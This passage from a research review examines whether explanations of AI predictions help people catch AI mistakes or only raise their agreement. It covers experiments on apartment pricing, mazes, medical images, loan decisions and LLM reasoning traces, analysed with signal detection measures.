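Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5. This measure separates people who changed their minds from people who would have agreed with the model anyway. Again, the weight did not differ significantly between the simple formula and the black box.

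The formula did matter when the model made a large mistake. Because the model valued bathrooms highly, it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three of them. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, perhaps because people made their own estimates first, which helped them notice the odd layout. The fourth experiment tested this idea by showing some people a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Again, people who saw the formula without the message corrected the price less, but those who saw both did about as well as everyone else.

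Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the model's formula overloaded people with numbers and distracted them from the apartment itself. Critics of explanations can cite the finding that people who could see the model's reasoning were worse at rejecting its mistakes. Those who think the effect is small or uneven can reply that these people did not follow the model more closely in general, and that a short warning removed the harm. An explanation's effect can therefore depend on details of the task unrelated to the explanation.

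### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The subject of the decision may matter as well. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested four kinds of explanation on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. Each person judged 32 cases, giving a first answer, seeing the AI's prediction, and then giving a final answer. One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw one of the following:

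- how important each factor was to the model overall
- how much each factor had pushed this particular prediction up or down
- similar past cases
- counterfactuals, meaning changes to the case that would have reversed the prediction

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain and trust it to the right degree. They found that many of the explanations met none of these aims on tasks that people knew little about. On the more familiar task, showing how much each factor contributed to the model's prediction met more of them. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the AI to the right degree, although many researchers consider them close to the way humans explain decisions.

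*Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2022 follow-up by the same researchers, covers three experiments and includes a more complex AI model. The overall pattern was the same, so the benefit on familiar tasks was not limited to simple models.

These results are evidence against any general claim about explanations, including the claim that they mislead people. But familiarity here is based on self-report. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests, which doesn't show expertise in either. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so something besides familiarity could explain the results.

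### When explanations lower trust

The students who saw LIME's explanations of the wolf classifier trusted it less because the explanations exposed a real fault. Explanations may also lower people's opinion of a system that works properly. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions by weighing goals, beliefs about the situation and preferences. The explanations came from the programs' own decision structure, so they were faithful to how the programs chose.

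A full explanation lists every goal, belief and preference behind a program's action, while a contrastive explanation covers only why the program did one thing instead of another. In Winikoff's example, an office robot uses its own staff card to get into the kitchen for coffee. The full explanation contains six items, including the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. If someone asks why the robot didn't borrow a colleague's card, the contrastive explanation contains only two items, that the robot had its own card and that it prefers to use it.

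Winikoff showed people six scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones and a third read none. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less likely than people who read none to believe that the system had done the right thing. Their trust was also a little lower. Winikoff describes this as a reduction in trust, but the difference was not significant. Contrastive explanations produced about half a point more trust than full ones on a five-point scale, but not significantly more than no explanation.

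Winikoff suggests that the full explanations were too long or complex. They may also have given people more to disagree with, since someone who had no objection to the robot's action might still object to one of its six reasons. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It was also small, with 104 people in the analysis after Winikoff removed 27 whose answers to different trust questions didn't match. Those removals could have affected the results, because trust was one of the outcomes. Participants also had no decisions to make, so they couldn't follow or reject the system's advice.

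The experiment does show that different kinds of explanation can affect trust differently. A researcher who tested only full explanations might have concluded that explanations make people doubt a system, but comparing full explanations with shorter ones would suggest that a shorter explanation can restore some of the lost trust.

### What an average can hide

Some people think explanations raise trust in right and wrong answers alike. They reply to the findings on accuracy that the gain from accepting more right answers can cancel out the loss from accepting more wrong ones, so accuracy can stay the same even though people rely on the AI more.

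Whether they cancel out depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose each case has two possible answers and the AI is right in a share $q$ of them. If explanations raise acceptance of right answers by $\Delta_R$ percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by $\Delta_W$, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = q\,\Delta_R - (1-q)\,\Delta_W$$

If the AI is right half the time, equal increases in acceptance of its right and wrong answers leave accuracy unchanged. If it is right 80% of the time and acceptance of both rises by ten points, accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, which would be hard to miss. For accuracy to stay flat with such an AI, acceptance of wrong answers has to rise four times as much as acceptance of right ones.

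Explanations can lead people to accept more of an AI's wrong answers without changing overall accuracy, because people often accept most of the right answers already. For example, explanations might raise acceptance of right answers from 90% to 92%, and of wrong answers from 50% to 58%. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern on the beer reviews.

The reply that average accuracy can hide a rise in reliance holds when the AI is wrong about as often as it is right, or when explanations mainly affect whether people accept its wrong answers. It is weaker when the AI is usually right and explanations supposedly make people more willing to accept everything it proposes, because their accuracy should then improve noticeably. It also fails against experiments that measured reliance directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how closely people followed the model on ordinary apartments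 and found no increase.

Finding that explanations didn't help people spot the AI's errors isn't enough to support the reply either. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) found that people could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, and that explanations did not significantly change this ability. The result would be the same whether explanations had made people accept more answers of both kinds or people had ignored the explanations.

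The two views are partly compatible, because an average effect near zero can hide harm in cases where the AI is wrong. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues describe earlier studies as finding no consistent benefit from explanations but suggesting that they can increase overreliance when the AI is wrong. To find out how often an average hides this, researchers would need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers from many experiments. Haag's meta-analysis can't provide them because it used only overall accuracy. Haag also couldn't test whether the AI's accuracy or users' trust changed the effect of explanations, because most of the studies either didn't report the necessary measures or were too similar to compare.

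## The view that overtrust comes from the cost of checking

Explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes in some experiments but not in others. Some researchers think this depends on how much work it takes to check an answer. On this view, people accept wrong answers because finding the mistake would take more time and effort than it seems worth. An explanation that makes mistakes easy to spot should therefore reduce overreliance, while one that takes as long to check as the task takes to do should make little difference.

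This view is mainly about behaviour. A person who accepts an answer to save effort may not trust the AI very much. But someone who rarely checks also rarely sees the AI's mistakes, and so may go on thinking it more reliable than it is.

### Checking or accepting

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, took the idea from behavioural economics, in which people weigh mental effort against rewards. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it with almost no effort, or engage with the task by working out the answer alone or checking the AI's. The choice depends on how hard the task is, how hard the explanation is to use, and how much the person gains by being right. People need not weigh these factors consciously.

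Under this model, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. It saves people little effort when the task is easy enough to do alone, or when the task is hard but the explanation is just as hard to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues think most earlier experiments fell into one of these situations. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, for instance, people could easily judge a beer review without help, while the written arguments about law school questions may have been too complicated to be useful.

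Suppose a worker earns 50 cents for every maze she gets right, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If she accepts all its answers, she earns an average of 40 cents per maze with no effort. If she solves a large maze herself, she earns 50 cents but would need 20 cents of that to make up for the effort. That leaves her with 30 cents, so she is better off accepting the AI's answers.

Now suppose the AI draws its route on the maze, and tracing the route takes only 3 cents' worth of effort. Four times in five the route is sound and she accepts the answer. One time in five it crosses a wall, and she solves the maze herself. Her average effort is 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 7 cents, which leaves her with 43 cents, so checking now pays. If the AI instead lists its route as a series of turns, and following them takes 12 cents' worth of effort, she is left with 34 cents and should go back to accepting. In general,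 checking pays when

$$c < (1-p)(B-s)$$

where $c$ is the effort of checking, $p$ the AI's accuracy, $B$ the value of a right answer and $s$ the effort of doing the task alone. The formula also implies that people will check a better AI less. If the AI in this example were right 95% of the time, even the 3-cent check would not be worth making, and the worker would accept every one of its remaining mistakes.

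### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model by asking online workers which of four exits led out of a maze. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored on their own in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a line drawn on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

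The first study had 340 participants, half with the drawn route and half with no explanation. The second added 170 people who received written directions. In a later study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer. The published estimates appear to be in log-odds, which convert to these odds ratios for accepting a wrong answer:

| Comparison | Mazes | Odds ratio | 95% range |
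|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs drawn route | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation vs drawn route | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No explanation vs drawn route | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written directions vs drawn route | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written directions vs drawn route | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| 1-cent vs 50-cent bonus | Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

An odds ratio above 1 means more overreliance in the first condition. For example, if people accepted 70% of wrong answers without an explanation, a ratio of 5.7 would mean they accepted 29% with the drawn route.

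On hard mazes, the drawn route clearly reduced overreliance, as the model predicts. Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected a reduction on medium mazes, but did not clearly find one. They predicted no difference on easy mazes and count that result as a success, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large effect in either direction. Written directions worked no better than no explanation at any level of difficulty.

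A third study tested whether making mistakes easier to see would reduce overreliance further. On hard mazes, 16 new participants saw a route that stopped when it hit a wall, and 15 saw one that turned blue after crossing one. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong answer. People who saw the route stop at the wall accepted fewer wrong answers than people given written directions or no explanation, but not clearly fewer than people who saw the ordinary drawn route. The samples were tiny, and each person saw only about three wrong answers.

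The blue line also makes these results difficult to apply elsewhere. To colour the line at the right place, a program must first detect the AI's mistake, and it could then just reject the answer. Detecting the mistake is easy in a maze, where a computer can look up every wall. But a program can't mark the point where a melanoma diagnosis goes wrong unless it already has a better diagnosis.

In the last study, 76 people could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or accept fewer credits to also see an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. So people valued the kinds of explanation that had reduced overreliance most more highly than the others. But 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

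Before using mazes, the researchers tried questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted in the text. They stopped those studies well short of the planned number of participants because the effect did not look large, and they did not report the results. They think that even the longer passages were too easy to skim, which would fit the model, but the published support comes from a task they adopted after another had disappointed them. The maze explanations were also perfect, in that they always showed exactly where the AI went wrong.

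### What an explanation lets people verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper compares the route through a maze to what computer scientists call a certificate. Colouring the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

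Most explanations don't make an AI's answer easier to check, because they describe how the AI reached it. An outline around the black dots on a mole lets a dermatologist confirm that the dots are there, but she still needs a biopsy to confirm that the mole is a melanoma.

The same explanation format can let readers verify one answer but not another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify the answer. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to show that the review is positive, because the critic may call the film terrible later on. The AI can also give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so that nothing looks suspicious, or a bad reason for a correct answer, which the reader may then reject.

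Fok and Weld tabulate 29 earlier tests of explanations, comparing the person and the AI together with either alone. Together they did better in all five tests where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better than either alone when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and they could have classified a borderline case differently.

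Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Fok and Weld think an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful. A faithful explanation, such as a list of thousands of numerical weights, can also be useless, though they still think faithful explanations can help people find faults in a model.

Fok and Weld also question whether following a wrong answer is always a mistake. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is sensible, yet under the usual definition it counts as overreliance whenever the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge people by whether they had good reason to expect the AI to do better than them. By that standard, it is sometimes reasonable for people in experiments to accept a wrong answer rather than check everything.

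### Two kinds of difficulty

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that explanations helped on easy decisions but not on hard ones, which seems to contradict the maze results. They gave 200 people short biographies and asked whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and 97 of them also saw the words that LIME identified as counting most for and against it. The researchers analyzed 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and measured the difficulty of each by how much people disagreed about it without the AI.

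On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies it reversed slightly. The trend was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). When Zhang and colleagues compared the two groups separately on easy, medium and hard biographies, none of the differences was significant.

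The two experiments used different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes longer to solve than a small one, but a patient person will find its single right exit. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it could plausibly describe more than one profession. Suppose the AI labels a surgeon who teaches at a university as a professor and highlights "university". A reader who is sure that the person is a surgeon can see that this word misled the AI, but a reader who is torn between the two professions cannot tell whether it justifies the label.

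These results fit the argument about verification well, but they fit the cost-benefit model less well. That model predicts that explanations make little difference when people can do the task without help, as readers could with the easy biographies. Zhang and colleagues had also expected no effect for the easy biographies. Many medical decisions, such as judging a doubtful mole, are closer to the hard biographies than to the hard mazes, because a doctor can look for as long as she likes and still be unsure.

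### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with people doing tasks from their own jobs. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory examined 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and about half also saw a heat map.

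Heat maps improved balanced accuracy in both experiments, from 88.6% to 96.3% for the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the radiologists. Neither group took longer to decide. Both gains are much larger than the average in Haag's meta-analysis, and both are relative to people who saw only the AI's answer.

But the two groups improved in different ways. Factory workers with heat maps accepted more of the AI's right answers (98.6%, up from 93.5%) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9%, up from 86.4%). Radiologists with heat maps accepted more right answers (82.1%, up from 72.4%) but overruled fewer wrong ones (50.8%, down from 57.7%). Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations made experts more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, but this was true only of the factory workers.

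The effort of checking could explain this. Factory workers had a picture of a faultless board beside each image, so when the heat map marked a spot, they could compare the two and see whether a part was missing. A radiologist whose heat map marks a faint shadow still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. Online workers with no factory experience improved by 6.3 percentage points on the circuit boards, nearly as much as the experts. This also suggests that the task itself made checking easy.

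But the evidence about wrong answers is thin. The AI's published accuracy figures imply that it made only five mistakes in each set of images, so a single misleading X-ray could have greatly affected the result. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar harm among 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations made the students more accurate when the algorithm was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

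### Making people think

A rival account is that people rarely examine explanations unless something makes them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, base it on the psychological distinction between fast, habitual thinking and slow, analytical thinking. They suggest that people form a general impression of how competent an AI is, then follow or ignore its advice out of habit. An explanation may improve that impression even if nobody assesses its content. If so, clearer explanations won't be enough to prevent overtrust, and designers also need "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt a quick decision, as checklists do in hospitals.

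In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing designs made people click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

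When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs restored less than half of the lost accuracy.

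Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. These figures imply that forcing made them about five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. The experiment had no prediction-only condition, so it can't show whether the explanations caused any of the overreliance.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but their lower ratings for trust (3.72 against 3.91 on a five-point scale) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) could be due to chance. The stronger result is a correlation between trusting or liking a system more and doing worse when its AI was wrong.

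Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, they chose both ingredients correctly 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. Other participants went from 3% to 6%, not a significant improvement. Both groups got better at finding the ingredient to remove.

### Declining to look

In most experiments, participants are shown the explanation whether they want it or not. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let them choose. Participants acted as loan officers for an American lender and used an AI's predictions to decide who should receive a real $10,000 loan. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, an article on an earlier version of the work, about 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores but only about 45% chose an explanation.

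Participants who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid were more likely than others to look at the predictions but less likely to look at the explanations. In one condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to skip the explanation. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender. Chan describes the behaviour as consistent with willful ignorance. People who wanted the profit had a reason to avoid the explanations, because participants who learned that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation.

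This suggests that effort is only part of what deters people from checking. An explanation can take seconds to read and still be unwelcome because of what it might reveal. Making it clearer would not solve that problem and might lead more people to avoid it.

A second experiment suggests that people also misjudge the benefits. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether this was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because participants could discount the label if it was based on the employment gap. Yet the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenters guided them through the reasoning.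 Neither experiment measured how often people accepted wrong answers, so both provide only indirect evidence about overreliance.

### Telling the accounts apart

Many of these results fit both accounts. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making reliance on the AI take more time or effort, since someone who has had to wait or answer first saves less by accepting its answer. The 50-cent bonus could have worked by making careful thought worthwhile or by interrupting a habit. The result with the line turning blue also fits both, because people can notice the change without thinking analytically.

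Two of the maze results favour this view. The ordinary drawn route reduced overreliance, even though nothing forced people to think about it and tracing it across a hard maze took some care. The written directions contained the same information and didn't help. If people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, they should have accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with no explanation, but there was no sign of this.

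The results from the biographies support the habit account. Even on the easiest biographies, people agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often than they chose those answers when working alone. Deciding for themselves would have taken almost no effort, so someone weighing effort against reward should have ignored the AI.

Neither account fully explains Chan's results. Habit doesn't explain why people looked at explanations more often once race and gender were removed, and an accurate weighing of costs and benefits doesn't explain why people offered less for an explanation that had just become more useful.

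The two accounts lead to different advice for designers. If the effort of checking is the problem, the dermatologist needs an explanation she can check quickly. Vasconcelos admits in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few methods that make checking much easier than doing the task, and says "Maybe we need to build some." If habit is the problem, the system should make her record her own diagnosis before it shows her the AI's. Current systems can do this, but she may find it tiresome and may reject more of the AI's correct warnings.

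## Whether explanations improve judgement or only raise agreement

A dermatologist who follows an AI's advice more often after seeing its explanations may have become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or she may simply agree with it more. Much of the dispute about overtrust persists because many studies use measures that don't distinguish between these two changes.

### Different measures, different verdicts

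Researchers have used the word "trust" for both an attitude and a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that both set out to measure trust. One had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and measured trust as the share of the AI's answers that they followed. Explanations raised that share. The other had people try to understand an algorithm for university admissions, and measured trust with a questionnaire. Explanations made no difference to the scores. These results are compatible because the first experiment measured a behaviour and the second measured an attitude.

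Scharowski and colleagues argue that reliance depends not only on trust but also on workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task. They cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. A trust questionnaire therefore can't show that explanations cause overreliance.

The rate of agreement with the AI can't show whether explanations improve judgement, because people should agree with the AI when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance through people's behaviour, and found little consensus on how to measure it. Sixteen experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported agreement.

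Whether a decision counts as overreliance can depend on the definition. Suppose a doctor wrongly thinks a mole is a melanoma, the AI makes the same mistake, and she removes the mole. The traditional definition counts this as overreliance because her final decision matches the AI's wrong answer. A newer definition, used in 10 of the 22 experiments, excludes it because the AI didn't change her mind. This definition covers only cases where the person and the AI first disagree, and measures how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right and keeps their own when it is wrong. The traditional definition suits a hospital that wants to know how many of the AI's mistakes get past its doctors, while the newer one suits a researcher who wants to know how many mistakes the AI caused.

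### Separating judgement from agreement

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate better judgement from readier agreement. It originally described an observer deciding whether a faint signal is present. Applied to AI advice, it assumes that each of the AI's answers looks more or less convincing to the user. Right answers look more convincing on average, but some wrong ones look convincing too, and she accepts any answer that passes a certain threshold. Discrimination is how far apart the right and wrong answers look to her, and acceptance bias is where she sets the threshold. If $H$ is the share of the AI's right answers that she accepts and $F$ is the share of its wrong answers that she accepts, then

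$$\text{discrimination} = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$\text{acceptance bias} = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the same formulas to study when language models act, defines $z$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Applying $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. This stretches differences near the ends of the scale, so a rise from 94% to 99% counts for about six times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

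Someone who accepts wrong answers as often as right ones has zero discrimination. The lower her acceptance bias, the more readily she accepts answers, and a negative bias means she leans towards accepting them.

Suppose that without explanations, a dermatologist accepts 80% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. As z-scores, these rates are 0.84 and −0.25. Her discrimination is the difference between them, 1.09, and her acceptance bias is the negative of their average, −0.29. If explanations only made her more willing to agree, she might accept 90% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones, which would keep her discrimination at about 1.1 but lower her bias to −0.73. If explanations only improved her judgement, she might accept 87% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, which would raise her discrimination to 1.65 and keep her bias at about −0.3.

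If explanations raise trust whether or not the AI is right, acceptance bias should fall and discrimination should hardly change. If overtrust comes from the effort of checking, discrimination should rise when an explanation makes mistakes easy to see. Senoner and colleagues found both patterns in their experiments. With heat maps, the factory workers' discrimination rose from about 2.6 to 4.1 and their bias barely changed. The radiologists' discrimination rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9, but their bias fell from −0.20 to −0.45. These figures are rough because they are based on so few AI mistakes.

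If people show a lower threshold for accepting AI answers when they see explanations, they may have become careless, but the same change would appear if explanations made every answer look more convincing, right or wrong. Accepting answers more readily isn't always harmful, since the AI may be more accurate than the person.

How readily people should accept an AI's advice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a threshold for acceptance that is too lenient for the stakes. For example, a dermatologist has reason to accept a doubtful melanoma warning more readily than a doubtful all-clear, because a needless operation usually does less harm than a missed cancer.

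The formulas assume that right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve of the same width, which may not be true. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which applies the theory to recommender systems that explain their suggestions, uses a measure of discrimination that doesn't require bell curves.

### Exam problems with five kinds of help

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but would mostly struggle to solve the problems, so they had little chance of checking the answers themselves. Each person saw eight problems with the AI's answers and judged whether each answer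 was correct. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

There were five conditions, with 25 people in each. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other groups also saw one of the following:

- the reasoning trace of DeepSeek R1, the model that had produced the answer
- a summary of that trace by another model, GPT-4o mini
- a one-sided explanation, in which a third model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct
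- a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones would get more of these problems right, but people who can't check an answer still face the same difficulty when it is wrong.

In the table, the acceptance rates and "false trust" are the published figures, and discrimination and bias follow from the formulas above.

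| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Acceptance bias | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |

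According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). The data don't fully support this. One-sided explanations made people more willing to accept answers, but they also raised discrimination from 0.16 to 0.44. If they had only increased willingness to accept, people who accepted 74% of the right answers would have accepted about 69% of the wrong ones, but they accepted 58%. Discrimination was highest with the reasoning trace, slightly above the two-sided explanation, and the two tied for the highest accuracy at 60.4%.

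People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, and their acceptance bias was almost the same as that of people who saw no explanation. Both the two-sided explanation and the summary led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone, although Palod and colleagues say only the two-sided explanation did so.

The results differ again for false trust, which they define as the share of the answers people judged correct that were wrong. They write in the introduction that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust", but by this definition it was highest among people who saw no explanation. The measure can also fall without people catching more mistakes. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people who saw nothing, but their false trust was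 5.4 percentage points lower because they accepted more right answers. Palod and colleagues suggest that participants knew too little to judge an answer without help, which is plausible but implies that the explanations helped them.

Only one comparison suggests that explanations increased overreliance. People who saw one-sided explanations accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, 3.8 percentage points more than people who saw no explanation. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. This range understates the uncertainty, because it treats each person's answers as independent of one another.

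The more encouraging results could also be due to chance. None of the four gains in discrimination over the answer alone is large enough to rule that out, and Palod and colleagues give no significance tests in their results. There is slightly firmer evidence that people accepted more right answers when they saw the reasoning trace or a one-sided explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that one-sided explanations are uninformative or that two-sided ones are better.

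Whether participants found an explanation helpful was a poor indicator of how accurately they judged the answer. After each judgement, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations were rated highest even though the model that wrote them had not produced the answers. People who saw the reasoning traces judged the answers as accurately as any other participants, but were the least likely to say the explanation had helped.

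People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called its trace helpful, and 35.6% of the time when they called it unhelpful. Yet their judgements were right less often with traces they called helpful (55.8%) than with those they called unhelpful (66.7%). People may have taken a confusing trace as a sign that something had gone wrong. But some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

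Participants also said whether they could solve each problem themselves. On problems they said they might solve with more time, people with one-sided explanations judged 61.0% of answers correctly, compared with 47.4% for people who saw only the answer. On problems they said they couldn't solve, the figures were 51.2% and 46.7%, so one-sided explanations left people little better than chance. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. With two-sided explanations, the figures were 64.0% and 56.7%, although these subgroups are smaller still.

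Two-sided explanations also have a drawback, because a model that must find objections to every answer will find them for right answers too. In the published example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed possible slips, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identified no actual error. Some readers may take such hypothetical objections as a sign that the answer is sound, but others may reject a right answer because of them. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted wrong answers 11.1 points less often than people who saw one-sided ones, but they also accepted right answers 6.3 points less often. Either difference could be due to chance.

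### Evidence from other tasks

More data on discrimination come from a series of experiments with simulated missions for drones and other uninhabited vehicles. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose which of two vehicles to send. A program recommended one of them and was right 80% of the time. A simple display showed how much weight the program gave to factors such as speed and fuel use. A more detailed one also showed how the program had scored each vehicle, so a careful user could notice, for instance, that it had ignored bad weather. The information displayed came from the program's own calculation, so it was more faithful than most post-hoc explanations.

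In the first of their two experiments, with 73 students, the detailed display lowered acceptance bias from −0.30 to −0.48 but did not significantly change discrimination, as we would expect if reasons only raise agreement. But when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments that used the task, they found that the detailed display improved discrimination and also raised trust and agreement. People accepted more of the correct recommendations but did not reject significantly more of the wrong ones.

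An explanation can therefore make people better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice without helping them catch more mistakes. This benefits people who would otherwise reject good advice, but not a reviewer whose job is to stop the AI's errors.

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found small changes in the same directions. Its acceptance rates imply that written explanations raised discrimination from about 0.27 to 0.35 and lowered acceptance bias from −0.39 to −0.49. The experiment also included a clearer case of persuasion. The AI assessed each car's price from photographs and from its specifications, and some of the 240 participants saw these two assessments separately. When the assessments agreed, these participants followed the AI more often than the others did, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the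 assessments disagreed, seeing the conflict made no difference to people's decisions.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets and applied signal detection to 16 conditions with explanations from four of them. They found no clear pattern in either discrimination or acceptance bias. This is evidence against a general effect of explanations in either direction, although explanations could still have large effects in particular tasks.

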